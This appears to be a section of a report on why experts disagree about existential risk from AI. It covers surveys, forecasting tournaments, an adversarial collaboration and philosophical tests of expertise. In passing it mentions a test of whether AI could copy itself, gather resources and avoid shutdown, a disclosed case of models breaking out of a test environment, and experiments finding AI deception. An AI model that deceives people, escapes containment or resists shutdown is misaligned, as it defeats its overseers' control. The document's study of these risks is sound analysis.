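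A different team surveyed 75 people from an overlapping set of organisations at about the same time, and got a median of only 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, even though its question also covered deliberate misuse and should have produced higher answers. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in the first survey. The second team also used a different answer format, a list of probabilities with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. The choice of specialists and the form of the question can therefore change the result about as much as the choice between specialists and other researchers.

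In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed a much larger panel for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant post, such as at an AI laboratory, a safety organisation or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of those recruited, 214 completed all three rounds.

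The panel considered 24 risks and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The panel still gave each of the 24 at least a 5% chance when it assumed that everyone would make practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks.

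Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy, so these numbers aren't estimates of existential risk. A wave of fraud could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone. This broad definition explains how the figures for environmental harm and unemployment could both exceed 10% even after those efforts.

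The panel was also much broader than the group MIRI's employee had surveyed. It included specialists in policy, ethics and security, many of whom wouldn't count as AI risk researchers in the narrower sense. When all the experts named the three risks that worried them most, no more than 27% chose any one risk, and disinformation and the concentration of power were among the three chosen most often.

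The panel has no comparison group, so it can't show whether risk experts are more worried than other AI researchers. Saeri and colleagues warn that their panel may be more worried than the wider population of experts, because some members nominated themselves. The team invited 826 people directly or on colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them took part. The remaining 109 or so presumably came through a public form and professional networks. Experts also estimated only the risks they said they knew about, and people who choose to study a danger may rate it higher than others would.

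### Does knowledge raise concern, or does concern attract specialists?

There are two main explanations for the gap between specialists and other researchers. One is that studying the arguments makes people more worried, in which case other researchers may be less worried because they haven't looked into the subject. The other is a selection effect, in which people who are already worried enter the field and studying it changes their views little. The specialists' greater concern would then be a poor guide to how the evidence affects an open-minded reader.

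The two explanations can produce identical surveys. Imagine 1,000 young researchers, 200 of whom are concerned about AI risk. Thirty of the 1,000 become specialists:

| | Concerned on entry | Unconcerned on entry | Persuaded by study | Concerned when surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 of 30 |
| Knowledge only | 6 | 24 | 14 | 20 of 30 |

In the first case, concerned people are eight times as likely as unconcerned people to enter the field, and nobody changes their mind. In the second, both groups enter at the same rate, and more than half of the unconcerned entrants become concerned because of what they learn. In both cases, a later survey finds that two thirds of specialists are concerned, compared with a fifth of the original 1,000.

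Field argues that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it, because respondents who knew safety concepts were less likely to hold sceptical views. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety, which would produce the same pattern.

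The correlation is also too weak to account for the gap. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. Answers to that statement had a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of 1.19. Each additional standard deviation of familiarity therefore went with a drop in agreement of about

0.23 × 1.19 ≈ 0.27 points.

For familiarity alone to explain the 1.70-point gap between safety researchers and academics, the two groups would have had to differ in familiarity by more than six standard deviations, which is impossible on Field's five-point scale given the spread of answers. Familiarity with one term is a crude measure of knowledge, and years of study could matter more than this result suggests. But other causes could explain much of the gap.

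Field's reading experiment could have separated the two explanations, because Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages. Three were warnings about the dangers of technology by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, the baseline, was a Wired article about preventing the misuse of AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and no passage had a clearly different effect from the others.

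This is weak evidence against the knowledge explanation. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. A comparison between two groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. That is a full point on the five-point scale if changes vary as much as the answers do. Reading a passage for less than five minutes is also a poor substitute for knowing a field. Many respondents had probably met the general idea before, and another short version would have taught them little.

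Gates's conversations were longer and seem to have had more effect. Five to six months later, 51% of the interviewees who replied said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. But there was no control group, and interviewees weren't asked whether the interview had made them more or less worried. Those who had already heard of AI alignment were only modestly more likely to accept the first argument in the interview (about 62%, compared with about 53% of those who hadn't).

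A third possibility is that specialists expect more from AI. In Field's survey, they were much more likely to think that existing methods could produce AGI, and Gates found that believing AGI will happen was close to a precondition for concern. This belief could lead people both to study AI risk and to worry about it. But it can't explain the whole gap either. Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that such machines would exist, and the conference participants still rated catastrophe about three times as likely as the other two groups did.

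Better data would come from following people over time. Researchers could ask everyone who applies to a safety fellowship to estimate the risk before admission decisions are announced, and ask again two years later. Applicants who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed out should have started with similar views and abilities. If those who got in became more worried than those who didn't, selection into the field couldn't be the reason, although the cause might be spending time with worried colleagues rather than the arguments themselves.

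A course for randomly chosen machine-learning researchers could deal with that problem. It would have to last weeks instead of minutes, cover the best objections as well as the warnings, and end with a test of understanding. The organisers would compare the participants' estimates with those of volunteers assigned to a course on another subject. If study makes people more worried, the estimates should rise most among those who learned the most, including those who began as sceptics.

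## Forecasting records of concerned and sceptical experts

Following researchers through their training could show why specialists worry more than others, but not whether their worry is justified. Past predictions are a second kind of track record, and more direct evidence on that question than citations. If the people who fear catastrophe had been the best so far at predicting how AI would develop, officials would have a reason to listen to them regardless of their h-indices.

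### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helps to lead, started the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters, chosen for unusually accurate past forecasts on short-range questions. Over five months they made forecasts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked alone at first, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally reviewed other teams' forecasts.

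It's hard to reward accuracy on a question about 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses the worry that forecasters might give low probabilities of extinction because nobody could collect a prize if humanity died out. For questions beyond 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. The organisers also offered prizes for persuasive explanations. Reciprocal scoring favours accurate forecasts only if the other participants' forecasts are accurate.

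The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000 by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports medians of 6% and 1% for extinction from any cause. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat.

Different expectations about AI progress explain only part of the disagreement. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and 23 experts estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The median was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. When participants divided an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share, despite the superforecasters' low estimates.

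The experts were an unusual sample. About 42% of them, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a major danger. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the movement's forum and asked applicants for their views on existential risk. One reader of FRI's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months debating existential risk may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so expertise may not explain the eightfold gap.

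Months of discussion changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that people who saw a high risk from AI made extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The researchers suggest that forecasters look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them.

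That may be right, but unbiased people could make the same forecasts if they expected the danger to come from systems far more capable than those of the next few years. The forecasters' overestimates of other people's worry are harder to excuse, though they could come from spending time with like-minded colleagues rather than from bias about AI itself.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

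By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* includes the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
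| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In 2022, both experts and superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters did so by more. This is some evidence against the view that experts worry about AI because they exaggerate its rate of progress.

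The superforecasters came closer than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. The best and worst of the tournament's groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions suited such rules because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that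 change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. An official relying on such forecasts would therefore do better to use a group's median than the forecast of its most famous member.

FRI then checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither side can claim that good forecasters share its view.

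However, the test was weak. Most of the 38 questions were not about AI, and the AI results probably share one cause, since faster progress in language models would raise several scores at once. The most and least concerned participants had also given similar answers on 45 shorter-range indicators, so scoring those answers reveals little about whose forecasts for 2100 are more reliable.

### What a Brier score can test

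The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. For the mathematics gold medal, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gives (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84. An uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than either group's score.

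That doesn't make the uninformed person a good forecaster. Events that deserve a 2.3% probability happen about once in 43 times, so a single bad score could be bad luck. Separating skill from luck requires an average over many questions.

Forecasts of extinction by 2100 cannot be scored yet, and they can be scored only if humanity survives. In that case, the experts' 3% forecast will receive a Brier score of 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast about 0.00001, where lower is better. The superforecasters will therefore do better by less than 0.001, on an outcome that both groups thought at least 97% likely.

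Survival would tell us almost nothing about who was right. Suppose somebody in 2022 thought that 3% and 0.38% were equally likely to be the correct figure. After seeing humanity survive to 2100, they should give the lower figure a probability of

0.9962 / (0.9962 + 0.97) ≈ 50.7%.

Seventy-eight years of evidence would have moved them by less than one percentage point. Over a thousand comparable centuries, the two estimates would imply about 30 extinctions and about 4, and the scores would soon differ. We can observe only one century, so any test has to use nearer events connected to extinction.

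### An attempt to settle the disagreement

FRI looked for such events in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call this an adversarial collaboration. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, whom FRI found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. Because FRI chose people who disagreed strongly, neither group's median is an estimate of what experts in general think.

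FRI asked both groups how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. A future in which AI took permanent control but left billions of people alive would not count. Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small change came from the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

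The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The groups also agreed about AI's long-term capabilities, though people often attribute the dispute to disagreement on that question. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned participants 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

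Participants then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. A good one for a concerned participant might work like this. She puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is the 25% she started with:

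0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

The event could change her mind a lot, but she expects that it probably won't happen and that she will end up slightly more worried.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer was expected to narrow a typical gap between a concerned participant and a sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. The near-term economic effects of AI, and progress in many of its abilities, mattered even less. This explains why forecasters in the tournament who made similar short-range forecasts made such different long-range ones.

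The two groups differed most about the more distant future. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping events was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The Forecasting Research Institute found much more agreement about the risk over the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being. The groups therefore disagreed more about timing than about whether AI could ever do great harm.

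The two groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the history of other species, many of which died out when a more intelligent one arrived. There are no published accuracy scores for either approach. A forecaster could in principle test whether people who trust long theoretical arguments make better or worse predictions, but FRI leaves this for later research.

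McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) later tried a different way to find useful questions. For *Conditional Trees*, they interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 more questions about events that might bear on AI risk. If enough of these questions resolve while the two sides still disagree, they could provide a better test of both sides than the first 38 did.

### The expert panel since 2025

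The tournament's forecasts date from before ChatGPT. More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. It surveys computer scientists, industry staff, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. Of the 76 computer scientists on the panel at launch, 41 were professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions.

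Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel forecast the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the chance at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These forecasts include disasters that most people would survive, as well as extinction.

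The two figures can't be reliably combined into one by weighting each scenario by its probability. FRI reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) points out that the panel had answered a different question: what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" thinks there is no chance that most of them will.

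The superforecasters no longer look more sceptical than the experts about the speed of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups give an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Over nine months, both groups raised their estimates of how much AI will change society by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much. The superforecasters also give a slightly higher chance (70%, against the experts' 62%) that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. But these experts aren't the ones who took part in 2022, so some of the convergence may reflect the change of experts.

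The first results suggest that the panel also underestimates AI. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best system to score 14% in 2026 on a test of very hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which the model solved five, so the miss was less dramatic than it sounds. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software tasks that AI would complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a system that managed 3.1 hours.

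Other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts were about right for two benchmarks and fairly close for two others. The median forecast for a fifth benchmark, on cybersecurity, was 20 percentage points too low. So recent forecasts haven't always underestimated progress, but their large errors have usually been underestimates.

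### Predictions by individual scientists

Public arguments more often rely on a famous person's mistake. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later hospitals still needed radiologists and were training new ones. Sceptics cite this as proof that Hinton overestimates AI. In a 2022 podcast interview, LeCun said that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were soon answering questions about such situations correctly, and people who worry about AI cite this as proof that LeCun underestimates it.

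In Hinton's defence, AI did become very good at reading some kinds of scan, and he went wrong partly because a radiologist's job involves more than that. LeCun could reply that a correct sentence about a table doesn't prove that a system understands tables. More importantly, we can learn little about existential risk from either example. Hinton made his prediction years before he left Google and began warning about AI, so it isn't evidence that concerned researchers are worse forecasters. LeCun's wider claim, that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, has no date, so it can't be scored.

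Forecasts are often too vague about timing to be proved wrong. FRI quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as expecting billion-dollar companies with ten employees "pretty soon". When the economist Tyler Cowen suggested two and a half years for companies run by two or three people, Altman agreed and thought it could happen sooner, so both men's forecast could be checked after that time.

Even dated predictions are weak evidence when a critic picks them. If two scientists each made 100 predictions and got 70 right, a critic of either one could publish ten of the 30 mistakes and make that scientist look unreliable. In the tournament, someone who reported only the four AI measures could conclude that the domain experts were the better forecasters, while someone who reported only hydrogen and carbon capture could conclude the opposite, both using accurate figures from the same 169 people. To compare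 Hinton with LeCun fairly, a researcher would have to collect all their dated predictions, including those nobody quotes, and have judges score them without knowing who made them.

### Whether extinction probabilities should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these numbers should have no role in public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only from past cases, from a theory, or as a subjective judgement.

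Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but AI has no similar past cases. People have proposed the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Theory can replace past cases when a system is purely physical, as with asteroid risk, but no comparable theory covers the development of AI. That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which people usually trust because of a record of success on similar questions. FRI's own scoring weakens this reason, because forecasters' short-range accuracy had no clear connection with their views about 2100.

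They also object on political grounds, arguing that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not enough. If it restricts the open release of AI models, for example, it burdens some companies and researchers because of a risk they may reasonably doubt. When they reposted the essay in 2026, they added that the estimates had not become more rigorous. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises FRI's expert panel.

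Forecasters concede much of this. Months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that such tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, FRI's research director, said that both groups could be wrong, but that explicit estimates give people a starting point and let them see where they disagree. Without numbers, two officials could agree that "the risk is serious" without noticing that one means 1% and the other 50%.

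Some policies also don't need a precise figure. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought the response to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity should be the same as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the sceptics' median was 0.12%, and that governments have to set priorities among many speculative dangers. But a government that does nothing is also relying on a judgement about the risk that no validated model supports.

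The dispute therefore matters most for expensive measures, such as a long halt to AI development, that would make sense if the risk is 20% but perhaps not if it is 0.12%. No forecasting record yet shows which estimate is more reliable. Testing new systems for dangerous abilities costs far less, and both groups in the collaboration said the test results could change their minds.

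## What a scientific record can show about a judgement of risk

Past forecasts can't settle whose estimate of existential risk is right, so officials have to look for other signs of whom to believe. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) lists five things a layperson can examine when two experts disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past success. He defines an expert as someone who knows many truths about a subject and can use them to answer new questions correctly, an ability that a person with a reputation for expertise may lack.

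### Goldman's tests

Goldman separates statements a layperson can check from those only a specialist can. An official can confirm that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, because the company disclosed it, but can't judge whether similar training would produce worse behaviour in a more capable system. Goldman suggests watching which expert keeps answering the other's objections. Quick, smooth replies are much weaker evidence, since practice at debating also produces them. On AI risk, this test doesn't clearly favour either side. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, each group understood the other's arguments but hardly changed its views.

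Counting experts works only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. If scientists X and Y both believe a claim H, the ratio is

When two researchers, X and Y, both believe a hypothesis H, the strength of the evidence their beliefs provide for H is the product of two ratios, [P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, not H)]. The first ratio is how many times more likely X is to believe H if H is true than if it is false. The second is the same ratio for Y, given that X believes H.

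Suppose researchers X and Y would each warn of a danger with a probability of 80% if it was serious and 20% if it wasn't. One warning has a likelihood ratio of 4, and two independent warnings have a combined ratio of 16. But if Y simply adopts X's opinions, Y's warning contributes a factor of 1 and the total stays at 4, as it would if a thousand people adopted X's opinions.

Researchers on each side of the AI debate partly depend on one another for their views. Many risk specialists came through the same fellowships and organisations, and many sceptical engineers learned from the same textbooks and work for the same few companies. Researchers who had barely thought about the subject before AI Impacts surveyed them are probably less influenced by the risk specialists, but they have less information to contribute. Goldman thinks the number of experts on each side can settle a question when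 nearly all of them agree, which they don't here. Otherwise, a smaller group can deserve more weight than a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

On Goldman's account, credentials record earlier experts' approval. They are therefore evidence only of what those experts were able to judge. Hinton's examiners at Edinburgh could assess a thesis on artificial intelligence, and the Turing Award committee could assess his work on neural networks. Neither assessed his ability to predict human extinction, and no university or prize committee has a tested way of doing so.

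Goldman considers past success perhaps the best evidence of expertise, because a layperson can often check an answer that only an expert could have given in advance. His example is an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people today could say whether it will happen, but anyone there on the day will know. An astronomer who is repeatedly right about such things earns trust, and some of that trust can pass to the people the astronomer trains. Researchers can't earn trust this way by forecasting the chance of extinction by 2100, because even survival would do little to show whose estimate was better.

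Some philosophers also object that a layperson would need expertise to apply these tests properly. Judging whether a reply meets an objection, for example, can require knowledge the layperson lacks. This seems right about the hardest technical disputes. Laypeople can more easily check experts' interests and credentials, which are often public.

### Skill at building and skill at foreseeing

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails and Klein had studied its successes, but they mostly agreed, and they settled on two conditions. The environment must have stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those links.

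Nurses in intensive care for newborns can meet both conditions, and some recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. Long-range political forecasters don't meet the first. Kahneman and Klein cite a study by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

The same professional can meet the conditions for one task and not for another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it the rule. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than hail. Work on AI also divides into tasks that differ in this way:

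| Task | Patterns to learn from | When results arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a neural network to train properly | Many earlier training runs | Hours to weeks |
| Predicting the test scores of the next model | The scores of earlier models | Months |
| Predicting how people will misuse a new product | Some, but products and users keep changing | Months or years, and often incompletely |
| Predicting whether AI far more capable than people would cause extinction | No past cases | Too late to learn from, or never |

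An engineer's citations mostly reflect success at tasks like the one in the first row. Risk specialists also get fast feedback on some of their work, such as trying to make a model misbehave, which succeeds or fails within minutes. But they have no more practice than engineers at the task in the last row.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. In AI, an engineer who has released ten systems without a disaster may conclude that the eleventh is safe, even if it can do things the others couldn't. If a specialist's warnings lead to new safeguards and nothing goes wrong, the specialist may credit the safeguards even if there was never any danger.

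These conditions apply to intuition. A good theory can sometimes replace practice, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such theory covers the development of AI. Experience could still help engineers notice that a situation is abnormal, an ability Kahneman and Klein count as a mark of real expertise. Officials should therefore take an experienced engineer seriously when the engineer reports that a system is doing something they have never seen before.

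An engineer's estimate of the probability of extinction is less reliable, however sure the engineer feels. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that Hinton personally puts the odds of AI killing everyone above 50%. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because skilled and mistaken intuitions can feel the same to the person who has them.

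### Closeness and certainty

The sociologist MacKenzie (1998) argues in *The Certainty Trough* that the people most certain about a technology are those who use or promote it without making it. Its makers are fairly uncertain, probably because they see the failures and doubtful choices behind a result, while users see only the result. Outsiders and supporters of rival technologies are also uncertain, so a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology has a trough in the middle. MacKenzie therefore considers it an oversimplification to say that the people who know a technology best trust it most and that outsiders fear it.

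In climate modelling, for example, the scientist Katharine Hayhoe says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype* that "The more you know about models, the less you trust them". She still relies on the models, which researchers constantly check against observations. A scientist can doubt a model's details and still accept its main results.

If the pattern holds for AI, the engineers who build models would be less sure of what their systems can do, and how safely, than the executives and investors who promote them. Among risk specialists, those who test models every day would be about as uncertain as the builders. Those who write about risk from other people's published results are one step removed, and may be too sure that a particular danger is real or that a particular safety method works. An official could therefore learn something by asking specialists how they know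 what they claim.

But the trough describes confidence in a technology, which doesn't translate directly into a probability of catastrophe. An engineer who isn't sure that a model will behave as intended may worry more than other people, while one who isn't sure that current methods can ever match human abilities may worry less.

O'Donovan and colleagues take the trough as a reason to be sceptical of people with political or financial stakes in a technology. One of their findings looks more like the simple pattern MacKenzie rejects. In their survey, 87% of AI researchers thought the benefits of AI matched or outweighed the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a separate survey. But this question measured optimism rather than certainty, and neither survey singled out people one step removed, so the comparison doesn't test the trough.

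Closeness to a technology can also make its faults harder to see. Lahsen interviewed and observed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with. She found that modellers were sometimes less able than users to identify the shortcomings of their own models, and that it was hard to separate the makers from the users. Makers and users are hard to separate in AI too, since an engineer may build one system while using several others. An official who consulted only the makers could miss problems that an outside tester would notice.

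### Whether anyone is an expert in this risk

If skill at building AI doesn't carry over to judging the risk of catastrophe, perhaps nobody is an expert on that risk. Judging existential risk involves machine learning, computer security, economics, politics and long-range forecasting, and no discipline trains people in all of these. Machine-learning researchers work on particular systems, and their job isn't to forecast how fast the whole field will move or how it will affect society.

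A philosophical version of the same argument starts from disagreement. If equally qualified people give estimates anywhere from almost zero to almost certain, then most of them don't know the answer. And if expertise requires knowledge, most of them aren't experts on this question, however much they know about neural networks. *If Anyone Builds It* also treats the lack of consensus as a sign of an immature field and advises readers to examine the arguments. That is reasonable advice for someone with time and technical training, but it doesn't help a legislator who has neither.

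Goldman allows for a weaker sort of expertise, in which a person knows the evidence and arguments about a question thoroughly but not necessarily the answer. Many AI risk researchers probably qualify. They can tell an official which experiments have found deception in AI systems, what objections critics have raised to those experiments and which replies have failed. Most of the machine-learning researchers in Field's survey knew little about instrumental convergence or scalable oversight, so they couldn't advise an official as well on these matters. An official could take this kind of advice from specialists without adopting their probability estimates.

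Knowledge of machine learning also rules out some errors. Training spreads what a model learns across billions of numbers, so there is usually no line of code that programmers can delete to stop a chatbot misbehaving. Someone who thinks there is might be wrongly reassured. Those numbers normally stay fixed while people use the chatbot, so an engineer can also correct someone who worries that it rewrites itself during every conversation. But Hinton and LeCun make neither mistake, so correcting such errors still leaves a very wide range of estimates.

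Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents researchers' views as valuable for showing how people close to AI perceive its risks, not for predicting what will happen. This is a sensible way to read answers about what worries people. It goes too far as a general rule, because engineers can often predict how a system will fail next month, even if they can't predict what will happen in 2080.

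### Interests and motives

Some people discount warnings about AI because risk specialists benefit from concern. Their grants and jobs depend on funders who take the danger seriously, and a specialist who concluded that there was no danger would weaken the case for keeping their own job and for hiring others. Goldman notes that a whole research community can exaggerate its evidence to attract money, and that laypeople have trouble detecting this because members vouch for one another.

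Similar suspicions apply to company scientists on both sides. Their reassurances may help a company avoid regulation, while their warnings may advertise how powerful its products are or support rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Strictly excluding anyone with a stake would rule out almost everyone who understands the systems, including professors whose laboratories depend on enthusiasm for AI.

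A study's funding can affect its conclusions. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may choose to sponsor studies of their more promising drugs. But the gap is large enough that readers should want to know who funded a study.

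Likelihood ratios show how much to discount. In this invented example, three scientists differ in how readily they would warn of a danger:

| Scientist | Warns if the danger is serious | Warns if it isn't | Likelihood ratio of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Has funding that depends on the danger | 95% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Would lose money by warning | 30% | 5% | 6 |

A warning from the specialist with dependent funding should still raise an official's estimate of the risk, though by less than a warning from someone with no stake. The strongest warning comes from the scientist who would lose money by giving it, but that scientist's silence offers little reassurance, because they would probably stay silent even if the danger were serious. It's often hard to tell which row a person belongs in, as with the company staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

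A researcher's reputation can also bias their judgement. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun owe theirs to neural networks, which may incline all three to overestimate what neural networks can do. LeCun also has a stake in his doubts about language models, since he would look right if they stalled. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds about the danger of AI late in their careers, which is more informative than a lifelong opinion if new evidence caused the change. But LeCun saw much of the same evidence and didn't change his mind.

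None of these motives refutes an argument. If a specialist publishes a test in which a model deceives its users, and a sceptic repeats it with the same result, it no longer matters who paid the specialist. Motives matter when people have to take a claim on trust. They also influence which experiments researchers run and which results they publish, so sound papers can still give a one-sided picture when taken together. Repeating tests corrects for this only if someone with different interests also chooses some of the questions.

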